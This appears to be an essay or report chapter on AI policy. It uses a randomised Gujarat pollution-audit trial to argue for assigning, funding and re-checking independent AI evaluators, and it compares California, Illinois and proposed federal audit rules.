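The system had strong safeguards on paper. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. Yet many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the trial, cost roughly $800, but factories under the old system reported paying about $480 on average, and factories and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300.

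Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly put 233 in a treatment group and left 240 under the old rules. The treatment had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900. This covered the average cost of the work and a small profit.
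- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges re-check factories under the old system. Auditors there did not know this might happen, and the results did not affect their pay. The re-checks let the researchers compare what auditors reported with what factories actually emitted in both groups.

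Under the old system, the colleges found that 56% of readings met the legal limit. The auditors had reported about 85%, so they overstated compliance by 29 percentage points. In the treatment group, the overstatement was about 5 points, roughly 80% lower.

The readings for airborne particles show how auditors had been misreporting. Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of factories above the limit, while the re-checks found 59% above it. Auditors placed 73% of factories in a narrow band just below the limit, where a factory passes without looking suspiciously clean, but the re-checks found only 19% there.

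The treatment did not end false reporting. Auditors of treatment factories still placed 39% in that band, compared with 14% in the re-checks. But a separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group, or about a fifth of the usual spread in the readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties if an auditor reported them accurately.

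### Which part of the treatment worked

Every treatment factory got the same package, so the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. Without re-checks, auditors could have taken the higher pay and still accepted bribes. If factories had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have helped auditors get rehired, even with re-checks. And without a proper fee, assigned auditors would have had to do work that the fee did not cover.

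Better auditors joining the treatment group cannot explain the result, because some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more truthfully in the treatment group. Gujarat already had a limit on consecutive audits and the threat of disqualification, so these could not have been enough. The researchers also found evidence that the accuracy bonus itself helped in the second year, but they had not randomised that comparison.

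It is risky to assume the effect would be the same size in AI, because the two settings differ in several ways. A college can measure the smoke from the same chimney and compare its result with the auditor's. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model could help someone make a weapon, there may be no measurement that settles the question. Automated tests are easier to re-check, because a second evaluator can run the same code and read the logs. Repeating a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues would be very expensive.

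Gujarat's regulator could also act on what it learned. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories at least once. An accurate AI evaluation may achieve less where no official can delay a release. Finally, many of Gujarat's auditors were inventing readings for a very low fee. There is no evidence that leading AI evaluators do anything similar, so reform might change their reports less. The trial's main lesson for AI is that the same auditors can report very differently when someone else chooses, pays and checks them.

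### How assignment makes honesty pay

The accuracy condition shows why assignment could have such a large effect. In the earlier example, an honest adverse report cost the evaluator $500,000 on average, compared with $200,000 for a lenient one.

Suppose assignment cuts the chance of losing the client from 50% to 10%. Some risk remains because the developer could refuse to cooperate or complain until the assigning body removed the evaluator. An honest report would then cost the evaluator $100,000 on average. A lenient one would still cost $200,000, so the honest report would be $100,000 cheaper.

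A smaller change might not be enough. If a broker cut the chance of losing the client only to 30%, honesty would cost the evaluator $300,000 and leniency would still be cheaper. The broker would then need to be combined with another measure, such as enough re-checks to raise the chance of catching a lenient evaluator from 5% to 8%, which would make leniency cost $320,000.

Re-checks alone could work if they raised the chance of detection above the example's 12.5% threshold. A government that is unsure how much assignment or re-checks would achieve would be wise to use both.

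### Proposals for AI

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund inspired by Germany's TÜV organisations, which inspect cars, machinery and other products. The first TÜV grew out of an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865.

Under one proposal, leading AI companies would pay perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund. At 2025 spending levels, this would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, and would move them to a different developer after a set period. Evaluators would have a protected way to report interference. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding companies together and provide the initial funding, but an independent non-profit would run the fund.

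At $500,000 per engagement, a $10 million contribution to such a fund would cover 20 engagements, and five companies each contributing that much a year would pay for 100. That is enough for eight evaluators that each need 12 to break even. The fund would also have to buy computing power, which OpenAI provided free for METR's inquiry.

Although the TÜV organisations share a history of pooled inspection, the manufacturer in the breast-implant case appointed TÜV Rheinland itself. A fund that depends on voluntary contributions has a similar weakness, because developers as a group may prefer managers who pick undemanding evaluators.

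In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) called on governments to require outside evaluation. The requirement would cover developers whose models exceed a set amount of training computation and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to start regularly engaging at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage.

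Anthropic wants government or pooled funding for evaluators, as well as money and other resources for new organisations that hope to become evaluators. Evaluators would have to certify their independence, which might mean disclosing their funding, shareholdings, board seats and employment ties. A cooling-off period could stop staff from moving straight to a developer they had examined.

To prevent "evaluator shopping", agencies could rate evaluators on published criteria, such as how rigorously they reason in public, and randomly assign the highest-rated ones to developers. Anthropic suggests this particularly for high-stakes cases, so developers might still choose their evaluators in other cases.

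Anthropic has an interest in these rules. Public funding would spare it a cost, and a legal duty would make competitors do what it already does voluntarily, but random assignment would take away its power to choose its evaluators. The framework also describes a government testing body that could eventually replace independent evaluators, a very different outcome from the self-sustaining market in the Oxford memo.

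*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 28 September 2026) proposes the most complete separation of developers from evaluators. In this memo, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh call for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, oversee them and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would pay a fee to finance the system, including support for new auditors, but would not choose who audited them.

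Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies' independence and expertise, making it harder for agencies to do neutral technical testing themselves. They therefore propose private auditors under federal oversight. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and whoever controls it would control the assignments.

### Objections

One objection to assignment is that it weakens competition on quality. An evaluator that gets the same amount of work however well it performs has little reason to invest in better tests. A random draw might also send a cybersecurity specialist to test for biological risks.

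Keeping a separate list of evaluators for each risk would easily solve the second problem. To solve the first, a government could give better evaluators more chances in the draw. Suppose six evaluators share 24 evaluations a year, and two have a high rating that doubles their chances. Those two would average six evaluations each, and the other four would average three. Gujarat's accuracy bonus rewarded good work in much the same way.

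Evaluators then compete to please whoever rates them rather than the developers. In Gujarat the re-checks supplied an objective score, but an agency rating "rigor" would have to use judgement, and might favour evaluators who write persuasively or use familiar methods. Repeating a sample of each evaluator's tests would give the agency a more objective basis for its ratings. Developers could still hire an additional evaluator of their own, provided the assigned one published its findings separately.

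An agency usually cannot impose a compulsory levy without the legislature. The opt-in fee avoids this problem, but the developer with the most to hide can stay out, and a developer that has joined might leave after a bad report. Competitors that pool money voluntarily may also worry about antitrust law, which is one reason Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run the fund. The compulsory levy has a precedent in the board that the US Congress created after Enron's collapse to oversee the auditors of public companies, which must pay a fee to support it. That fee funds oversight, but the companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

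Even a well-funded scheme may not find enough specialists. Gujarat's trial had 42 audit firms in its first year, while only eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum, and few of those can test for any one risk. In 2024, NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* cited a "substantial gap" between the demand for experts in responsible AI and the number ready to do the work. Rules against conflicts of interest would shrink the pool further, since many people who understand advanced models have worked for a developer. Rotating evaluators frequently would also waste knowledge, because those working inside a company need time to learn how it works.

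A government can assign evaluators to developers without rotating them often. If only one organisation were competent to test for a certain risk, a fund could appoint it for three years at a fixed fee, and the developer could not dismiss it during that term. If the term were not renewable, the evaluator would also not have to worry about being reappointed. The government could use those three years to fund a second evaluator. Random assignment could begin with automated tests, because more organisations can run them and a replacement can start quickly.

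The hardest objection is that a government paying for evaluations may also want a particular result. Officials may want a national champion to look safe, or a company they are fighting with to look dangerous. The accuracy condition applies to them as much as to a developer. If an evaluator that embarrassed the government had a 50% chance of losing $1 million of public contracts, honesty would again cost it $500,000 on average.

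Recent events in Washington give some grounds for this worry. In August, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticised the White House's framework for evaluating the most advanced models because it would keep the criteria and the names of the companies and "trusted partners" secret, so outsiders could not tell who had judged a model or how. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports political attacks on some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long worried about AI. A hostile administration could use such ties to justify excluding evaluators whose findings it disliked.

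A government can reduce this danger by giving up some of its discretion. It could set the levy by a formula, so that the money does not depend on each year's budget, and pay the proceeds into a fund whose managers serve fixed terms. The fund could publish its criteria and hold the draw in public. Evaluators should also be free to publish without approval from whoever pays them, subject to the usual protection of secrets. Officials could still change the rules or remove an evaluator from the list, but it would be harder to do so unnoticed.

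## Official recognition of evaluators and required audits

Losing a place on an official list hurts an evaluator only if customers care who is on it. A government can make them care by vouching for the evaluators it lists, as California mainly did in 2026, or by requiring developers to hire one, as Illinois did that year.

### Registration, accreditation, licensing and certification

People often use these words loosely, but they mean different things for an evaluator:

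- **Registration** puts an evaluator on a public list once it has supplied its details. Officials need not check whether it is any good.
- **Accreditation** is a judgement that an evaluator is competent, usually after assessors have compared its staff and methods with a standard. Others may still do the same work without it.
- **Licensing** gives legal permission to do the work, so nobody may do it without a licence.
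- **Certification** applies to the product or company under examination. An accredited laboratory might certify a kettle, for example.

The names of laws don't always match these meanings. California's new register of AI auditors is partly a licence, because only people on it may sell certain audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes California as creating a licensing process for independent verification organisations (IVOs), the state's term for AI auditors it has designated as experts in assessing risk. But an auditor can work in California without becoming an IVO, so the designation is closer to accreditation.

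Readers may also mistake an evaluator's accreditation for certification of the model it tested. If a developer advertises that an officially recognised evaluator tested its model, some customers will assume that the state approved the model. California's laws require the state to publish a disclaimer on its website, but few customers are likely to look for it.

### A signal of quality and a barrier to entry

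Recognition could help with the used-car problem. In the earlier example, a careful evaluation cost $300,000 and was worth $500,000, but buyers would pay only $250,000 because half of the evaluations on offer were worthless. If accreditation raised the share of careful evaluations to 80%, buyers would pay up to $400,000. Careful evaluators could cover their costs as long as the share was above 60%, so accreditation could work even if it let in a fair number of bad evaluators.

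The assessors still need a way to tell careful evaluators from careless ones. If they cannot rerun a test, they may rely instead on qualifications, years of experience and written procedures, in which case accreditation would reward evaluators who are good at paperwork.

Recognition also costs money. If it added $200,000 a year to the hypothetical evaluator's fixed costs, the evaluator would need 13 engagements to break even instead of 12. A requirement for experience could be a bigger obstacle, because a newcomer might need accreditation to win the clients who would give it that experience. Established evaluators often help write the criteria, and can sincerely believe that their own way of working is the only responsible one.

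A government can lower this barrier by recognising evaluators for particular kinds of test. A team of five could then qualify to test AI models' hacking skills without showing it could audit a whole company. The government could also give newcomers provisional recognition and re-check more of their work.

If the law requires customers to use recognised firms, slow recognition can delay compliance, as happened with medical devices in the European Union. The EU adopted stricter rules for devices in 2017 and required certifiers to seek official designation again. In 2023 it gave makers of many existing devices until 2027 or 2028 to comply, partly because too few certifiers had been designated.

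### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the fullest version of official recognition in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In outline, their plan works like this:

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, if they can show that their methods will achieve those outcomes.
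3. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators and follow its rules, but they can choose which one.
4. The government checks whether each regulator achieves the outcomes, and can suspend or withdraw the licences of those that don't.

Unlike an evaluator, a private regulator would write detailed rules for its clients as well as test their models. The argument for this is that governments may know what outcomes they want but lack the expertise and speed to work out how to achieve them. Private regulators could pay high salaries, invest in new testing methods and compete to offer effective oversight at a lower cost. Ball's plan uses similar private bodies, but offers developers legal protection for joining instead of requiring it.

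Regulatory markets guarantee demand, which makes the entry condition easier to meet. The accuracy condition is harder to meet because developers would prefer a lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent leniency by judging regulators on their results.

That could work well for self-driving cars. If the target were one serious crash per million miles, a regulator whose clients drove 100 million miles should see about 100 crashes. A total of 150 would be strong evidence that its rules were too weak.

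Judging regulators by their track records would work badly for catastrophes, which are rare. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance of causing one each year under a good regulator and a 1% chance under a bad one. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 99% under the good regulator and 90% under the bad one, so a clean record would barely help the government tell them apart. The government could instead measure something more frequent, such as how many attacks get past a model's safeguards, but it would then need the technical expertise that relying on these regulators was supposed to make unnecessary.

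### California's designated verifiers

California's SB 813 is much weaker than a regulatory market. As enacted, it gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for becoming an IVO. The agency must consider at least whether applicants can assess the risks of AI systems, employ people with enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and stay independent of the companies they assess. Applicants must also describe the benchmarks and methods they plan to use.

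An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. This stops the company from offering a bonus for a favourable report, but the company can still hire a different IVO next time, which was the more important threat to honesty in the accuracy condition.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. These must cover failures to follow standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence.

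The threat of suspension is stronger when more clients require an IVO. In the earlier example, a lenient report became less profitable than a strict one once the sanction for it rose from $4 million to more than $10 million. Suppose the original $4 million did not include the loss of a designation, so that suspension had to add the other $6 million. An evaluator with 12 engagements a year makes $2.4 million from them before fixed costs. If every client insisted on an IVO, a suspension of two and a half years would deprive the evaluator of $6 million. If only three of the 12 engagements depended on the designation, the suspension would have to last ten years.

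SB 813 states that nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or use AI in California. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. Developers have some reason to hire an IVO because its work can be relevant if somebody later sues them, but the law offers no other direct benefit.

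Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its standards, its methods and any changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence. It may remove trade secrets and sensitive security information if it describes and justifies what it removes and keeps the original for five years. These reports could help researchers compare IVOs' methods. They don't have to include what an IVO found at any company, so customers will not learn which models did badly from them.

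### California's register of auditors

AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, covers a wider group of auditors. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, only those on the register may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

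To register, an auditor must list its accreditations and the laws it audits under, describe its procedures and explain the basis for any claims about their accuracy. The law doesn't require officials to check an auditor's competence before registering it. The public can report misconduct, and if an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it after giving it a chance to respond.

The rules on conduct are more demanding:

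- Auditors may not examine systems or controls that they helped to design or run.
- They may not assign people who worked on the subject of the audit for the client during the previous 12 months.
- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit.
- Every report must state the audit's limitations, including any gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received.

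Earlier versions would also have barred auditors from joining a client within 12 months of finishing an audit. The final law drops this restriction, so an auditor could apply for a job with a developer immediately after auditing it.

The last rule on the list could improve accuracy, because auditors must now mention a narrow scope. But the report goes to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

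Unlike other evaluators, licensed accountants and their firms satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids duplication, and accountants have long experience of checking controls. The arrangement may also give them an advantage over small AI evaluators, who will have to adapt to new rules.

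The fees could matter for small evaluators too. The law caps them at the reasonable cost of running the scheme, and *AB 1405* (Senate Committee on Appropriations, 2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The higher figure equals everything the hypothetical evaluator makes from one engagement. If 500 registered, each would pay $10,000 to $20,000. The final scheme may also cost less than the estimate.

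Many organisations that test dangerous abilities may not need to register under AB 1405. For example, an evaluator that only measures whether a model can write malware is probably not auditing the controls that state law requires. The bill is therefore better suited to regulating future compliance auditors than to creating more organisations like METR.

### Illinois's yearly audits

Neither of the California laws requires any developer to have an audit, although one news report, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026), refers to the state's "new audit requirements". Illinois does require audits, under SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) quotes Pritzker as saying that Congress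 and the president should be passing similar legislation.

According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, the Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the required audits start a year later. A developer must be audited every year if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and its corporate group earned more than $500 million in the previous year. If a company crosses these thresholds later, the duty applies after 90 days.

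The auditor must be independent and have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of the most advanced models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection adds in its bill summary that auditors get access to all materials they reasonably need. Their reports must name the people involved, describe the methods and disclose conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign them.

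Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer that fails to hire an auditor or publish the report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a move from transparency to verification. However, the auditor verifies that the developer has complied with the act, and much of the act requires the developer to write a safety framework and follow it. If a developer promises in its framework to test for biological risks before every release, an auditor could confirm that it ran the test each time without asking whether the test measures anything useful. Auditors must also assess the developer's internal controls,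 and a good auditor would probably notice a worthless test, but a weak one could pass the developer without running any evaluations.

Illinois has no register or licence for these auditors. Developers will have to decide who is competent, and the attorney general could presumably challenge a poor choice only afterwards. The act also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from accountancy. Large accounting and consulting firms may therefore get much of the work and hire technical evaluators as subcontractors. Desai, who runs an assurance firm, argues that such audits need both kinds of expertise and that neither alone qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

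### The federal draft and the White House accord

The Great American AI Act would go further than either state. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that large developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year. The IVO would check whether the developer was complying with the act and whether its safety framework and protections were adequate. Checking adequacy would make it much harder for a developer to pass by following a weak framework.

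A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the IVOs, set rules on their qualifications and conflicts of interest, and discipline those that broke them. Developers would have to give IVOs unredacted documents and access to staff. The centre would receive the results, refer possible violations to the attorney general and publish summaries that combined the findings of many audits.

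This is close to Hadfield and Clark's plan, although IVOs would check developers against federal requirements instead of writing their own rules. It also lets one office decide who may work as an evaluator. PBS News described the existing US centre's informal reporting to the White House. If that reporting continued under the act, an administration could pressure the centre to refuse a licence to an evaluator it disliked.

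So far the federal government has relied on a voluntary promise. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The companies agreed to four layers of protection: internal controls, a team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

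*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord creates no legal duty, but the article says it leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law. The article also notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines in December. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), each company has committed to hiring an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to having minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

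The table compares the two Californian laws, the Illinois law, the federal draft and the accord.

| | Who must buy | Who qualifies | Who pays | What the public sees | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Auditors that meet state criteria, due by January 2028 | The company under assessment, at market rates | The criteria for IVOs, but not necessarily their findings | Suspension or loss of designation |
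| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Anyone who registers and follows the rules, from January 2029 | The client | Details of the auditor, but not necessarily its reports | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, yearly from 2028 | Independent auditors with demonstrated competence | The developer | A redacted report and a summary | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for the developer |
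| Great American AI Act (draft) | Large developers, twice a year | Federally licensed IVOs | The developer | Combined findings from many audits | Loss of licence for the IVO, and possible enforcement against the developer |
| White House accord | Nobody by law, but six companies have promised | Not defined | Not specified, but presumably the developer | Not specified | None |

In all of them the developer can apparently choose its own auditor, so none uses the neutral assignment that worked in Gujarat.

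### Whether demand should come first

Governments can give evaluators a credential by officially recognizing them, and can create demand for their work by requiring developers to hire them for audits. Whether governments should start with the requirement and expect evaluators to appear in response depends on how many audits it creates and whether anyone can do them properly when it takes effect.

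Mandates that cover only the largest developers may create little work for evaluators. The experts who drafted Europe's code expected similar duties to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. If Illinois's law covered the same number, it would require 5 to 15 audits a year. The hypothetical evaluator needs 12 engagements to break even, so the law could support at most one. The federal draft would double the number of audits and could support at most two.

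These figures would be higher if full audits were more profitable than the evaluations in the example. If each audit left an evaluator $400,000 instead of $200,000, the evaluator would need only six audits, and the federal draft could support five evaluators. Auditors would also hire specialists to run particular tests. But a developer might use one audit to satisfy several laws, so a second state's mandate might add little work.

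The White House accord illustrates the timing problem, because the companies have promised to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls the auditors will check. An auditor that started immediately could document the existing controls or help the company write its standards. But an auditor that helped write the standards would later be judging its own work, which California will forbid for covered audits.

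When standards don't yet exist, the easiest audit is one that checks documents, confirming for example that a company has a policy, a responsible manager and a record of meetings. A developer that wants a quick and predictable audit will prefer this to open-ended testing. Requiring audits this early could therefore create a profitable industry that has little reason to learn how to test models. The industry might also oppose stricter standards later, because they would raise its costs.

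Recognizing evaluators before requiring audits has the opposite weakness, because a designation may not bring in new clients. An evaluator that spent $200,000 to obtain one would then lose money. SB 813 could therefore leave California with detailed criteria for designation but very few applicants.

But a mandate may not win support without official recognition of evaluators. The California committee blamed the failure of earlier bills on uncertainty about who may audit, which SB 813 and AB 1405 start to resolve. Virginia may follow a similar route. A law there orders a study of how to license IVOs, which the Transparency Coalition says could lead to a bill in early 2027.

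It is probably best to pass the mandate first but delay its start. Evaluators and their investors would know that customers were coming, and officials would have time to develop standards and recognise some auditors. Illinois allowed almost 18 months between the signing of its law and the first audits. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers use the time for a trial audit, which would also give evaluators early work and show which parts of the standards were too vague.

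The delay before audits become compulsory has to be long enough for official recognition of evaluators to be in place. California's criteria for IVOs are due on 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audit requirement begins, so Illinois developers may have to choose their first auditors before those criteria are available. A government could help by publishing draft criteria early, paying for a few pilot audits and limiting the first compulsory audits to questions that evaluators already know how to answer.

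### Making audits comparable

A required "audit" can mean anything from a week of interviews to a year of work inside the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish them. The levels range from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that should work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for developers of the most advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The highest levels would need better technology and more capable auditors than exist today.

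A law could use such levels to require a basic audit at first and a deeper one later. They would also give new auditors somewhere to start, since a small team might manage a first-level audit but not a continuous one. The main danger is that readers will mistake a level for a safety rating, when it describes how much confidence an audit can provide. A dangerous company could undergo a more thorough audit than a safe one, so reports should always state the findings next to the level.

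The quality of an audit also depends on conditions that recognition alone cannot create. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists expertise, independence, access and standards. California's laws deal with three of these but give auditors no right of access, so an IVO could meet all the state's criteria and still see only what its client chose to show it. Illinois and the federal draft do provide for access.

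The Center for Democracy and Technology has warned that reliable tests are hard to build, and this applies to audits too. Even an independent auditor with full access will mislead people if it relies on a bad test. This gives governments a reason to fund the development of tests before making audits compulsory, and to let auditors report that they could not reach a conclusion.

### Procurement and insurance

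Brundage and colleagues also identify customers and insurers as sources of demand for audits. A government that buys AI can require its suppliers to be audited without waiting for a law that covers every developer. California already requires AI companies seeking state contracts to address risks such as bias and harmful content, according to Fox-Sowell. It could later ask some of them for an IVO's report, which would give evaluators a reason to seek the designation.

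Procurement lets the government start small. It might require audits only for AI that handles medical records, learn what the audits cost and then extend the rule. But officials who buy software mainly want to know whether it will work safely in their own department. They have less reason to ask whether it could help someone attack a power station, unless the government tells them to.

Insurers have a stronger financial interest in accuracy, because they pay when something goes wrong. An insurer that relied on a lenient evaluator would lose money on claims and might stop accepting its reports. If developers needed insurance, an evaluator's reputation with insurers could partly replace official recognition. Insurance companies played this role in the early years of Underwriters Laboratories, which they supported because electrical faults were causing expensive fires.

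A lower insurance premium covers the cost of an audit only if the saving is large enough. If a $500,000 audit led an insurer to cut a developer's premium by 10%, the audit would pay for itself only if the premium had been more than $5 million a year. A smaller company would need a cheaper audit or another reason to buy one, such as an insurer that refused to cover it without one.

Some private audit schemes are already developing. Desai describes one offered jointly by the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, a company that links AI standards to insurance. It combines a standard audit of a company's security controls with a certificate for AI agents, and AIUC's part includes technical tests every three months. This suggests that ordinary commercial risks can create demand for audits without a mandate. Insurers are much less likely to create demand for tests of catastrophic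 risks, since they can exclude such losses from their policies.

### Objections from business groups

The four business groups that called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" wanted auditors to have proper credentials, follow clear standards, protect confidential information and face consequences for misconduct. Their letter, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, did not reject audits outright. As written, AB 1405 and SB 813 now meet several of the groups' requests.

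The California Chamber of Commerce also objected to an earlier version of SB 813 that put a seven-member commission in charge of standards. It argued that seven people could not know enough about AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. The objection was good, and the final law has no such commission. Instead, the agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups should know more about the technology, but the engineers' employers will have an interest in criteria that are easy to meet.

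TechNet, a trade association, warned that states were creating conflicting rules. It cited an IVO proposal in Ohio, a pilot programme in Connecticut and California's bills. A developer could end up paying for several audits that differed only slightly, which would take up the time of scarce auditors without making anyone safer.

States can reduce this problem by recognising one another's auditors and accepting the same report for several purposes. SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards and accept equivalent reports where practicable. A federal law could create a single system, but the Great American AI Act is only a draft. The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws on AI developers and has not proposed compulsory audits of its own. The patchwork is therefore a stronger reason to coordinate state laws than to wait for a federal one.

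The industry is also divided about compulsory audits. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for qualified third parties to test advanced models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He likened this to the approval of new aircraft, and wanted the government to have the power to block or reverse a model's release. Large developers can afford audits more easily than smaller rivals, so their support is partly self-interested. But the revenue thresholds in Illinois exempt most small companies, at least from the direct cost.

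Business groups generally prefer standards from established international bodies, which bring together thousands of specialists. The Chamber itself notes that developing these standards takes many years, and a test of AI abilities can be out of date within a year. Governments could use international standards for rules on conflicts of interest, record-keeping and access, which change slowly, and have a smaller expert group revise the list of acceptable tests every few months.
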